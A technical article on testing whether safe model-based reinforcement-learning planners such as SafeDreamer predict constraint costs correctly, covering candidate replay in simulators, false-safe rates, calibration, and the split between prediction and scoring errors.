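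Matching the average cost isn't enough either. If a robot's true cost averages 2 per thousand-step episode, a head that outputs 0.002 at every step matches that average exactly but doesn't distinguish hazardous steps from safe ones.

An adjustable cost weight, λ, can also hide a biased cost head. If the head predicts half the true cost of everything and λ depends on measured cost, as in OSRP-Lag, λ can rise to compensate until it reaches its cap. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) describes a related multi-agent method in which uniformly rescaling the predicted cost does not change the weight.

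Low cost during training adds little to an audit, because the world model keeps changing. The violations in a training log come from thousands of successive versions of the cost head, and the audit tests only the final version.

Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that a planner is safe. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the true simulator in place of a learned model, so its 15-step predictions were exact. It still had difficulty staying safe in SafetyPointGoal2 and SafetyPointButton1. They attribute this to its short horizon and lack of a cost critic.

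### An earlier planner with a worst-case cost

Three years before SafeDreamer, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, built a planner without a latent. Four or five neural networks, each trained on a different part of the data, predicted the robot's next sensor readings. A separate classifier made of decision trees labelled each predicted state as a violation or not. For each future step, the planner used the highest cost implied by any network's prediction. It then filtered and ranked the candidates much as OSRP does.

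Liu and colleagues compared the robust planner with one that used the same models but subtracted a penalty for cost from the reward. In the first 10,000 training steps on Safety Gym, the robust planner committed 16 violations in Point Goal1 and 231 in Point Goal2, while the penalty planner committed 184 and 746. This is good evidence for filtering candidates before ranking them. Because both planners used the same kind of models, the comparison provides little information about how accurate those models were.

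### What to log at every planning step

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues advise recording each candidate's predicted cost and reference cost, whether it met the constraint, and by what margin. They found no established protocol for a paired-candidate test, but the log below would be enough to run such a test.

| Save | Because otherwise |
|---|---|
| The full simulator state | Candidates can't run from the state in which the planner scored them |
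| The observation and the latent, including the recurrent memory | A misread scene looks the same as a bad forecast |
| Every candidate, with its round and rank | False-safe candidates near the top of the ranking can't be counted |
| The predicted cost of each future step, before discounting or scaling | A violation predicted for step 3 that happens at step 12 looks like a correct prediction |
| Any uncertainty estimate, such as each network's own prediction | A confident mistake looks the same as a guess |
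| The chosen plan, with its own predicted cost, the limit and λ | The plan that mattered most may have no prediction to check |
| The executed actions | A safety filter or a motor limit may have changed them |
| All random seeds and the version of the model | Nobody can reproduce the predictions |

The log should also record when too few candidates met the limit. The planner may then act on a plan that it predicts to be unsafe, and a violation that follows is not a false-safe error.

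With the simulator state and the seeds logged, an experimenter can check before any analysis that restoring a saved state and rerunning the same candidate gives the same return. *MA-WAM* (2026), which describes a multi-agent planner, did this and got a return that was identical to the last bit. If the returns differ, some of the testbed's state is missing from the log.

Predicted and true costs also have to refer to the same moments. SafeDreamer holds each action for four simulator steps, so one predicted step may correspond to four true costs, and a 15-step plan covers 60 simulator steps. The replay buffer pairs each action with the cost that follows it, so an off-by-one error in the log would misalign every comparison.

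Storing the candidates and their predicted costs takes little space. For a robot with two controls, 3,000 candidates of 15 steps contain 90,000 action values and 45,000 predicted costs. At four bytes each, these values take up 0.54 megabytes per decision, or about 135 megabytes for an episode of 250 decisions.

### Discounted and undiscounted cost

A discount makes later violations count for less, while the simulator counts them all equally. SafeDreamer's discount of 0.997 makes little difference over a 15-step plan. A robot that spends every step in a hazard has a predicted cost of 14.7 and a true cost of 15.

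Liu and colleagues used 0.4 for cost, over a horizon of eight steps. If the model correctly predicts that a candidate will be in a hazard for all eight, the discounted total is

$$1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots + 0.4^7 \approx 1.67,$$

against a true cost of 8. If it correctly predicts a single violation at the last step, the total is 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016. A planner that treats anything below 0.01 as safe would accept this candidate and the robot would enter the hazard, even though the world model had foreseen it. The fault lies in the discount, and more training would not fix it. Undiscounted step costs make the two kinds of error easy to tell apart.

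### A plan's horizon and a whole episode

SafeDreamer multiplies the predicted cost of a 15-step plan by 1,000/15 to compare it with an episode's cost limit. If the model correctly predicts one violation, the scaled cost is about 67 before discounting, while the true cost of executing the plan is 1. Comparing these two numbers would make a correct prediction look like a large overestimate.

Adding up the predictions of successive plans also counts the same violation more than once. If the planner looks 15 steps ahead and replans at every step, 15 plans cover each moment. When all of them correctly predict the same one-step violation, their predicted costs add up to 15 instead of 1.

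A limit per plan can also permit far more violations than it appears to. Latyshev and colleagues note that a limit of 1 on a three-step plan would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. A cost critic covers a longer horizon, but its estimate assumes that the robot later follows its usual policy, so it can't be checked against the true cost of the candidate's own steps.

The comparison should therefore use the unscaled predicted cost of one candidate and the true cost of the same steps.

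### An expected value and a single outcome

Suppose the world model predicts a cost of 0.2 for a candidate that can incur at most one violation. When the robot executes it, the true cost is either 0 or 1, and neither result shows that the prediction was wrong. If the simulator is deterministic, repeating the candidate doesn't help, because the outcome is the same every time. In that case, the 0.2 reflects the model's uncertainty about the scene rather than randomness in the world.

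Researchers can test such predictions by grouping candidates with similar predicted costs and counting how many violate the constraint. Of 100 candidates with a predicted cost of 0.2, about 20 should violate it. If 45 do, the model underestimates the danger for that group.

Some planners, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, use the worst prediction among several networks at each step instead of an expected value. Suppose each of five networks predicts exactly one violation for a candidate, but each puts it at a different step. The average predicted total cost is 1, but taking the worst case at every step gives 5 before discounting. The worst-case total explains why the planner rejected the candidate, but the average is the one to compare with the true cost. SafeDreamer's latents are partly random, so the predicted cost of the same candidate can vary between rollouts, and the experimenter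 should average several.

### What published results and released code record

Huang, Liu, Latyshev and their colleagues report cost as totals or averages over episodes or training, so readers cannot pair a prediction with its outcome.

OmniSafe's code comes closer to recording the predicted cost. The robust cross-entropy planner in OmniSafe (2023) returns the number of feasible plans at each planning call and the highest, mean and lowest predicted episode cost. OmniSafe's constrained cross-entropy agent logs the same four quantities. These summaries could show that a planner often has no feasible plans, but they cover all the sampled plans, so they don't give the predicted cost of the plan the robot followed. The constrained cross-entropy agent's log also can't be used to test a learned cost head, because the agent computes cost from predicted observations with a fixed function.

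An audit also can't rely on a method's name, because the code may calculate cost differently from the paper. OmniSafe's version of the robust planner applies no discount to cost and scales the total to 1,000 steps. For a candidate whose only predicted violation comes at the last of eight steps, the formula from the 2020 paper gives 0.0016 and OmniSafe's gives 125.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2024) released the code for SafeDreamer and more than 80 trained models covering 20 tasks. Their instructions don't mention a log of predicted costs, but an experimenter could add one to the planner and audit the existing models using the supplied evaluation command, which requires no further training. They recommend starting with the OSRP-Vector models because the files are small, but those models read cost from reconstructed observations, so testing the cost head requires the larger image-based OSRP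 or OSRP-Lag models.

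## Replaying the planner's candidate actions in the simulator

The planner's log records a predicted cost for every candidate action, including the thousands the robot never carried out. Executing those candidates in the simulator gives their true costs, which can be compared with the predictions. Wang and colleagues found no established protocol for this comparison and recommend one in their October 2026 survey, *Towards Safe World Models*. They would accept recordings of past runs in place of a simulator only if the tester reports the assumptions needed to infer what untried actions would have done.

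A check that takes less computation skips the replay and looks only at the plans that the robot executed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) does this for reward by comparing the executed plan's predicted return at each step with the return that the robot then received. Every planner in the study overestimated its return, by about 2 units at the shortest horizon. This check can reveal general overestimation, but it can't show whether the planner rejected safe plans or passed over better ones. The return received also depends on all the later replanning.

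### The procedure

1. Save the simulator's full state at a planning decision, together with the planner's observation and memory.
2. Collect candidates from the planner's first and last search rounds, and from sources that don't depend on the world model. Add the plan that the planner settled on, which may not be among the candidates it scored.
3. Use the world model to predict the cost of every candidate, including those that the planner didn't propose.
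4. Restore the saved state, execute one candidate to its last step without replanning, and log the true cost at each step. Do the same for every other candidate.
5. Compare the predicted and true costs over the same steps.
6. Repeat from many other saved states.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) takes candidates from four sources that would also suit a safety test. Two are the first and last rounds of the planner's search. The last round matters most because the planner forms its plan from it. The first round comes before any selection, so comparing the two shows whether the search has drifted towards candidates that the model misjudges. The other two sources are action sequences recorded in earlier runs from similar starting points, and simple hand-built sequences such as a constant push, random actions or a sine wave. These don't depend on the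 model, so an experimenter can use them to compare two world models on identical candidates. For a safety test, it makes sense to add some deliberate violations, such as driving straight at the nearest hazard.

The set should also contain a manoeuvre known to be safe, such as braking. Wang and colleagues point out that perfect ranking does not help if the planner never proposes a safe option. They recommend reporting how often the planner's own candidates include the known safe alternatives and how often it finds no acceptable candidate.

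The number of candidates can affect how often the planner's choice succeeds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction*, executed every candidate in a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube to a target position. With 72 candidates, the one that the model scored best succeeded in 37.5 per cent of trials. With 288, it succeeded in only 6.2 per cent, although every trial included at least one candidate that would have worked. A test with 50 candidates may therefore overstate how well a planner performs when it normally compares 500.

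Replaying every candidate from one SafeDreamer decision takes 180,000 simulator steps, so replaying a hundred decisions would take 18 million, many times what SafeDreamer needed for training. The experimenter can instead execute all the top-ranked candidates and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results so that they represent the full set.

The saved states should come from throughout each episode. At the start, the robot may be too far from any hazard to reach one within a single plan, so even a model that always predicted zero could score well there.

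Sometimes the only way to restore a state is to reset the simulator and repeat the earlier actions. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this for Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, because setting the state directly did not restore the physics solver's internal state.

Some simulators also add random events, such as pushes on the robot. If each candidate meets different pushes, a safe plan may look worse than a dangerous one by chance. When *Second Thoughts* (2026) executes alternative actions, it restores the simulator's state and, where the software allows, uses the same random numbers for each alternative. This makes the comparison fair but gives only one outcome per candidate. To estimate a candidate's expected cost, the experimenter has to replay the whole set of candidates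 with each of several random-number sequences.

### Scoring eight candidates

Suppose a planner has a cost limit of 1 per plan, considers eight candidates, and predicts their rewards correctly, so only its cost predictions can be wrong. The gap is a candidate's true cost minus its predicted cost.

| Candidate | Reward | Predicted cost | True cost | Gap | Planner's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
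| A | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 | accept | false-safe |
| B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | accept | correct |
| C | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | accept | correct |
| D | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | accept | false-safe |
| E | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | reject | correct |
| F | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | reject | false-unsafe |
| G | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | accept | correct |
| H | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | reject | correct |

The planner accepts five of the eight candidates and chooses A, which has the highest reward. The gap for A, the plan that the robot would follow, is 4, while the average gap over all eight is only 0.625. That average makes the model look fairly accurate, but it is low partly because the overestimate for F cancels the underestimate for D.

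**False-safe and false-unsafe rates.** If ĉ is a candidate's predicted cost, *c* its true cost and *d* the limit, the two rates are

$$\text{false-safe rate} = \frac{\#\{\hat c \le d,\; c > d\}}{\#\{\hat c \le d\}}, \qquad \text{false-unsafe rate} = \frac{\#\{\hat c > d,\; c \le d\}}{\#\{\hat c > d\}},$$

where # means "the number of candidates with". Two of the five accepted candidates, A and D, are false-safe, a rate of 40 per cent. One of the three rejected candidates, F, is false-unsafe, a rate of 33 per cent. The false-unsafe rate is worth reporting because a planner that rejects everything has no false-safe candidates and gets nothing done.

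An experimenter can also divide the number of dangerous candidates the planner accepts by the total number of dangerous candidates. Four of the eight candidates exceed the limit and the planner accepts two of them, so it misses half. Adding a hundred obvious crashes for the model to reject could make this figure look excellent, and adding a hundred obviously safe candidates would do the same for the false-safe rate. Reports should therefore give raw counts separately for each source of candidates.

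**Calibration by predicted cost.** Grouping candidates by predicted cost shows where the model goes wrong. The three with a predicted cost of 0 have an average true cost of 1.33, and the two with a predicted cost of 1 have an average of 2. The other three have an average predicted cost of 3.33 and an average true cost of 3. The underestimates are concentrated among the candidates that the planner accepts. (A real test would need far more candidates in each group.)

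Lowering the planner's limit to 0 as a safety margin would exclude D, but the planner would still choose A. No margin can remove a false-safe candidate with a predicted cost of exactly zero.

**Rank agreement.** A planner that penalises cost, or falls back on the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, also needs the model to rank candidates correctly. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is 1 when the orders by predicted and true cost match, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For these eight candidates it is 0.44. The model correctly orders 15 of the 21 pairs in which both the predicted and the true costs differ, and four of its six mistakes involve candidate A.

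Perfect rank agreement would not make the planner safe. If a model predicted half the true cost of every candidate, its rank correlation would be 1, but the planner would accept a candidate with a true cost of 2.

**Selection regret** measures how much the planner loses by trusting the model's choice. Wang and colleagues define it as

$$U(\tau^*) - U(\hat\tau),$$

where τ̂ is the candidate that the planner selects, τ* is the best candidate that really meets the limit, and *U* is a candidate's value according to the simulator. Here τ̂ is A and τ* is B. If *U* is simply the reward, the regret is 8 − 9 = −1, so the planner appears to have beaten the best possible choice. It managed this only by breaking the limit.

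Subtracting a penalty from *U* corrects the sign of the regret. If each unit of cost above the limit takes away 2, A is worth 9 − 6 = 3 and the regret is 5. But the regret then depends on the size of the penalty. It is clearer to report that the planner chose a plan 3 units over the limit, and to report regret only for choices that comply. Wang and colleagues also suggest counting the hazardous candidates near the top of the model's ranking. One of the three accepted candidates with the highest reward is hazardous, as are two of the top four.

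### How well two released models choose among their candidates

Zhang and Li carried out most of this procedure on DINO-WM and on JEPA-WM, another released model that plans towards a goal image in the same way. They measured whether candidates reached a goal, not whether they were safe, but their results show that a replay test can reveal a lot about a planner that seems to work well.

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In PointMaze, the planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. In Wall, an agent must go through a door to reach the next room. Push-T is the block-pushing task. In MetaWorld reach-wall, a robot arm must move its gripper to a point beyond a wall. DINO-WM was tested on only the first three because its released MetaWorld version had been trained on a different task.

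Each task had 144 episodes. At the planner's first decision in each episode, Zhang and Li collected 64 candidates from each of the four sources, each lasting 30 simulator steps. The model scored each candidate by the squared distance between its predicted final latent and the goal's latent, and the simulator then executed the candidate from the same start. A candidate's goal error *J* was its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that counts as success, so it succeeded if *J* was below 1.

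To judge the model's choices, they calculated a normalised regret:

$$\text{NR} = \frac{\sum_i \left(J_i(\hat c_i) - J_i^*\right)}{\sum_i \left(\bar J_i - J_i^*\right)}.$$

For episode *i*, *J*ᵢ(ĉᵢ) is the error of the candidate that the model scored best, *J*ᵢ* is the lowest error in the set, and J̄ᵢ is the average error. Suppose these are 1.4, 0.4 and 2.4. The model's choice is 1.0 worse than the best candidate, and a random pick would be 2.0 worse on average, so the normalised regret is 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. A model that always picks the best candidate scores 0, and random picking scores 1 on average.

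The table gives the normalised regret for each source. For the last column, the model rescored the final round using images of the outcomes the candidates actually reached.

| Task | Model | First round | Recorded actions | Hand-built | Last round | Last round, actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | JEPA-WM | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
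| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| MetaWorld | JEPA-WM | 0.34 | 1.99 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

On the first three tasks, both models chose better than chance from every source of candidates, but they did worst on the planner's own final candidates. Zhang and Li argue that several rounds of selection by the same score leave similar candidates, whose remaining differences are the ones the score detects least well. This is a good reason not to rely on random or hand-built candidates alone, since on PointMaze they would have made JEPA-WM look about twice as good as it was on the planner's final candidates.

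The model did worse on MetaWorld. Its choice from the last round was barely distinguishable from a random pick, and its choice from the recorded actions was much worse than random. In 26 per cent of episodes, at least one of the recorded actions succeeded, but the model never ranked a successful one first.

### Success with and without replanning

Zhang and Li then let the planner act, using two search sizes. The small search scored 320 candidates per plan, and the full search, which the models' developers had used, scored 9,000. The planner either replanned six times per episode or made one plan and followed it to the end. In the single-plan runs, Zhang and Li also executed every candidate from the final round of the search. These are the results for JEPA-WM, as percentages of the 144 episodes. Coverage is the share of episodes in which at least one final candidate succeeded.

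| Task | Search | Success with replanning | Success with one plan | Coverage | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | small | 89.6 | 61.8 | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze | full | 91.0 | 77.1 | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Push-T | small | 36.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Push-T | full | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Wall | small | 54.9 | 27.1 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
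| Wall | full | 87.5 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

DINO-WM behaved similarly, losing between 7 and 26 percentage points when it could not replan.

A single plan can fail because no candidate would have worked or because the model ranked a bad candidate above a good one. It can also fail because the planner executes the average of the elites without scoring it, and that average can fail where the top-scored candidate would have succeeded. In the small search on PointMaze, ranking was the main problem. The search found a successful candidate in 130 episodes, but the model ranked one first in only 81 of them. On Push-T and Wall, the small search usually found no successful candidate. Executing the average instead of the top-scored candidate changed the success rate by up to 7 points, sometimes improving it.

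After the full search, the top-scored candidate performed within three points of a random one from the final round. The benefit of the search came from the earlier rounds, which had already narrowed it. On PointMaze, about 16 per cent of episodes still had successful candidates that the model did not pick.

The usual success rate doesn't show this difference. With replanning, JEPA-WM solved about 90 per cent of PointMaze episodes with either search, even though its final choice was much better than random with one search and no better than random with the other. A low violation rate could hide poor cost predictions in the same way. Replanning is also less able to correct safety errors, because a robot that turns the wrong way can usually turn back on the next plan but can't undo a collision.

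### Checks on the replay and limits of the result

Zhang and Li checked the replay before relying on the comparison. For every single-plan episode on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, they restored the logged start, repeated the logged plan and got the logged outcome. They also confirmed that testing for a goal error below 1 gave the same result as the official success test for every candidate.

In Wall, moving straight up or down into the border made the simulator divide by zero and return no valid position, so they excluded two of the 64 hand-built candidates. MetaWorld episodes did not repeat exactly from one run to the next, so they scored and executed all of an episode's candidates within one run, from the same restored state, and checked that repeating the first few actions led to the logged position.

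The results were different in a separate test, where Zhang and Li had JEPA-WM rank 32 scripted candidates for each start and measured outcomes differently. On Push-T, the model put a best candidate first in 2.4 per cent of cases, against 5.8 per cent for random ranking. On MetaWorld, it never did so in 750 attempts. Both the candidates and the measure had changed, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

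Zhang and Li trained two replacement scorers, one for PointMaze and one for Push-T. Both ranked fixed sets of candidates more accurately than the original score, but neither raised the success rate. An improved cost head might also fail to raise it, because a planner that uses the new head will search different candidates from the ones in the test set.

Adapting the study to safety would require comparing predicted and actual constraint violations at every step, as well as replacing the goal with a hazard. All its candidates came from the first decision of an episode, and both the score and the success test depended only on the final state. A plan that passed through a hazard could therefore receive a perfect score.

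### Separating prediction errors from scoring errors

A model can misjudge a candidate because it predicts the wrong future or because it scores the right future wrongly. The last column of the first results table isolates the scoring errors. For this column, Zhang and Li rendered an image of the state that each candidate had reached, encoded the image, and measured its distance to the goal as usual. This bypassed the predictor, so any remaining error came from the encoder or the distance measure.

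On PointMaze, JEPA-WM's normalised regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so prediction errors caused nearly all of the regret. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even a perfect predictor would have helped very little in choosing among the final candidates.

They also scored the outcomes against the goal from a different episode. This would have made little difference if the score had merely favoured generally sensible movement. But on the final candidates for PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, the regret rose to between 1.01 and 1.33, no better than random. On the other candidate sets it stayed between 0.38 and 0.87, so part of the ranking there did not depend on the particular goal. A similar control could work for safety, comparing the predicted costs with true costs calculated from another episode's hazard layout. If the agreement barely changed, the cost head would probably be responding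 to something general, such as speed, rather than to where the hazards are.

Li and colleagues extended the comparison to 48 sets of candidates from the cube task. When the model ranked candidates by their predicted outcomes, its top choice succeeded in 14 sets (29.2 per cent). When it used encoded images of the actual outcomes instead, its top choice succeeded in 24 (50 per cent). Ranking by the simulator's own measure of success, which gives a perfect choice, raised this to 26 (54.2 per cent). Of the 12 extra successes, ten came from correcting the predictions and two from correcting the score.

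Individual cases can show the same distinction. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs of LeWorldModel, a latent world model trained from scratch on images of a task. They restored the simulator to the planning step and executed an alternative that the planner had evaluated. In the cube task, a plan succeeds if it brings the cube within 4 cm of its goal.

In one case, the original plan left the cube 10.00 cm from the goal, while the alternative left it 1.49 cm away. But when the model encoded images of the two actual outcomes, it gave the failure a goal distance of 207.37 and the success 345.24. A lower distance counts as better, so this was a scoring error that ranked the failure above the success.

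In another case, the model ranked the actual outcomes correctly, with distances of 227.16 for the failed plan and 81.32 for the successful alternative. But the distances it had predicted beforehand were 2.87 and 55.00, which wrongly favoured the failed plan.

In a third case, Zeng and colleagues changed only the colours or texture of the scene, and the robot failed. It succeeded when they restored the original appearance for just the first planning call. All three cases come from runs chosen because they failed, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Zeng and colleagues add that the cases show where an inconsistency appears, not what caused it inside the model.

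### Planning with exact predictions

You et al. replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator to test what the planner would find with better predictions from the start, which rescoring a finished set of candidates doesn't show. For every candidate in every search round, they copied the current state, executed the actions, and encoded an image of the result. One search takes 9,000 simulated plans, so they limited the test to 100 start-goal pairs per setting.

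They ran it with both the model's usual straight-line distance between latents and their own graph distance as the measure of distance to the goal. The graph distance is the length of the shortest route through a graph that links similar latents from the training data. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its second column gives the number of steps between the start and the goal in a recorded run. TwoRoom is a navigation task much like Wall.

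| Task | Steps to goal | Straight-line, learned predictor | Straight-line, exact predictor | Graph, learned predictor | Graph, exact predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| TwoRoom | 50 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube | 25 | 44 | 56 | 59 | 76 |
| Cube | 50 | 44 | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Cube | 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| Push-T | 25 | 90 | 94 | 88 | 95 |
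| Push-T | 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 |
| Push-T | 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

For the longest Cube goals, exact predictions raised the success rate by 7 points when the planner scored them with the straight-line distance and by 24 points when it used the graph distance. Better predictions therefore helped more when the scoring was also better. Even with both improvements, the planner failed in about a quarter of Cube trials, so some failures had other causes.

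In TwoRoom, the planner that used straight-line distance did worse with exact predictions than with the learned predictor. With exact predictions and goals 25 steps away, it failed on 16 pairs, 11 of which it had solved with the learned predictor. In all 11, the agent stopped beside the doorway. Moving on towards the goal would have increased the straight-line distance before reducing it, so with exact predictions the planner kept the agent where it was. You et al. suggest that the learned predictor's errors had made moving forward look better than it was, and that moving forward happened to be the right choice.

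### Applying these controls to predicted cost

None of these studies measured a safety cost, but the same separation works for one. After executing a candidate, the experimenter encodes the actual images and runs the cost head on the resulting latents. If the resulting cost is c̃, the gap splits into two parts:

$$c - \hat c = \underbrace{(c - \tilde c)}_{\text{scoring error}} + \underbrace{(\tilde c - \hat c)}_{\text{prediction error}}.$$

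Candidate A had a predicted cost of 0 and a true cost of 4. If the cost head outputs 3 when it is run on the actual images, then 3 units of the gap come from prediction and 1 from scoring. In a model with a running memory, such as SafeDreamer, the experimenter has to start from the saved memory and feed in the images and actions in order, because encoding a single image would produce a latent unlike any the cost head was trained on.

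The scoring error covers everything from the camera to the cost head, so it doesn't show whether the encoder discarded the hazard or the cost head failed to use it. The actual images may also contain information that the planner never had. For example, if a pillar hides a hazard until the eighth step, the control counts the missed hazard as a prediction error, although no model could have located it from the first image.

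Errors in the predictor and the cost head can also cancel, as they seem to have done in TwoRoom. Suppose the predictor always places the robot 5 cm too close to a hazard, while the cost head treats the hazard's radius as 5 cm too small. The predicted costs are then correct. If the developers correct only the predictor, every path that enters only the outer 5 cm of the hazard becomes a false-safe candidate. They would therefore need to repeat the paired-candidate test after changing either part, even if the change made that part more accurate.

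## Why true costs exceed predicted costs, and by how much

True costs tend to be higher than predicted costs for two reasons. The world model can be biased and predict too little cost on average. Even without this bias, the planner searches for plans with low predicted costs, so it tends to pick those whose costs the model has underestimated.

Wang and colleagues distinguish both of these problems from a third, harm that the cost rule leaves out. In SafetyPointGoal1, for instance, the rule does not count harm to the vase, so better predictions would not protect it.

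### How bias builds up over a plan

Shmueli and Shperberg derived an exact formula for the gap while developing CA-MAMBA (Cost-Aware MAMBA), a method that trains a team of agents inside a world model. CA-MAMBA doesn't search over candidates. Its agents learn a policy from short imagined runs, and the formula compares the cost of that policy in imagination with its cost in the real environment (in their experiments, a simulator). Both runs last *H* steps and draw their starting latents from the same distribution. The gap is

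$$J - \hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big( B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t) \big),$$

where *J* is the expected true cost, *Ĵ* is the expected predicted cost, and γ is the discount applied to both. The two biases are

$$B_c(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu_t}\big[c_t - \hat c\,\big], \qquad B_V(t) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\nu_t}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{P_t(\cdot\mid x,a)} \hat V_{H-t-1} - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a)} \hat V_{H-t-1}\Big].$$

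The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the current latent and *a* is the action.
- ν*ₜ* is the distribution of latents and actions that occur at step *t* in the real environment.
- *cₜ* is the average true cost at step *t* for a given latent and action, and *ĉ* is the cost head's output for them.
- *Pₜ* is the distribution of the next latent in the real environment, and *P̂* is the world model's prediction of that distribution.
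- *V̂ₖ*(*x*) is the discounted cost that the model predicts for the next *k* steps from *x*, with *V̂*₀ = 0.

*B_c* is the cost head's bias at the current step. *B_V* is how much the model's error in predicting the next latent changes the predicted remaining cost.

Suppose a robot drives past a hazard for three steps, with no discounting. At the start, the model predicts that the robot will miss the hazard, so *Ĵ* = 0. But the robot drifts and is inside the hazard at the last step, so *J* = 1.

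| Step | True cost | Cost head's output | *B_c* | Predicted remaining cost from the actual next latent | Predicted remaining cost from the predicted next latent | *B_V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The biases add up to 1, the whole gap. The proof replaces the model's forecast with real steps, one at a time. With no real steps, the total is the original prediction of 0. After one real step, the model starts from the drifted position and predicts 0.7. After two the total is 0.9, and after three it is the true cost, 1. Each increase equals the bias at one step.

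In the formula, the *B_c* terms add up to the scoring error, here 0.1, and the *B_V* terms add up to the prediction error, here 0.9. The formula also gives the step at which each part of the prediction error arose. The argument also works for a single candidate, since a fixed list of actions is a simple kind of policy. As before, errors of opposite sign can cancel.

Predictions for teams of agents have an extra source of error. CA-MAMBA's world model samples each agent's next latent state independently, given the current situation. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and always swerve towards the same wall, which is the left wall half the time and the right wall otherwise. They collide every time, but a model that samples their moves independently predicts a collision only half the time.

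### A safety margin too wide to use

With limits on the two kinds of error, the formula gives a safety margin. Let ε*_c* be the largest average cost bias at any step. Let ε*_P* be the largest average transition error, where the transition error is the total variation distance between *Pₜ* and *P̂*, meaning the biggest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The gap is then at most

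$$\Delta = \varepsilon_c \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t + c_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t = 13.1\,\varepsilon_c + 83.2\,c_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P$$

at CA-MAMBA's settings of γ = 0.99 and *H* = 14. Here *c*max is the width of the range of possible costs per step. It is about 1 in the robot tasks, where each step above a speed limit costs 1, and it equals the number of units in the StarCraft battles, where the cost counts lost units. If a policy's imagined cost is at least Δ below a limit, its expected true cost over those 14 steps is within the limit. Transition errors weigh more than cost-head errors because one wrong step can spoil the predictions for every later step.

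In the robot tasks, Shmueli and Shperberg put the cost head's average bias at no more than 0.004 per step, which adds only 0.05 to the margin. The problem is the transition error. A limit of 25 per thousand-step episode allows a cost of about 0.33 in 14 steps, so the margin would leave no room for any cost unless the transition error were below about 0.003. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, the transition error estimated from the training logs was 0.73 per agent. That implies a margin of about 61, although the gap between true and predicted cost over 14 steps can't exceed 13.1. The margin exceeds that maximum, which makes the bound useless, whenever the transition error is above 0.16.

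The figure of 0.73 is an upper estimate of the model's transition error. It measures the difference between the model's forecast and a latent inferred after the next observation arrives, and even a perfect forecast would differ from that latent. The true error may be much smaller, but the logs can't show whether it is.

### The gap in 18 training runs

Since they couldn't compute a useful margin, Shmueli and Shperberg measured the gap between true and predicted costs for three runs in each of six settings. In the StarCraft battle, 8m, eight marines fight eight others. In the HalfCheetah task, two agents each control three of the robot's joints. As in SafeDreamer, a multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The costs in the table are discounted totals over 14 steps.

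| Task | Limit per episode | Multiplier | Imagined cost | Realised cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 0 | adjusted during training | 0.728 | 1.083 | 33% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | adjusted during training | 0.037 | 0.056 | 35% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | adjusted, starting at 1 | 0.092 | 0.281 | 67% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | fixed at 1 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 83% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | adjusted, starting at 1 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 79% |
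| HalfCheetah | 5 | fixed at 1 | −0.011 | 0.009 | 220% |

Imagined cost was lower than realised cost in 17 of the 18 runs. The exception had almost no realised cost (0.004). In the first two rows, which are the method's main settings, the shortfall was about a third, though it was 68, 23 and 4 per cent in the three HalfCheetah runs. The shortfall in the last row exceeds 100 per cent because the cost head can output small negative numbers. Three runs per setting are too few to tell whether the multiplier affects the gap.

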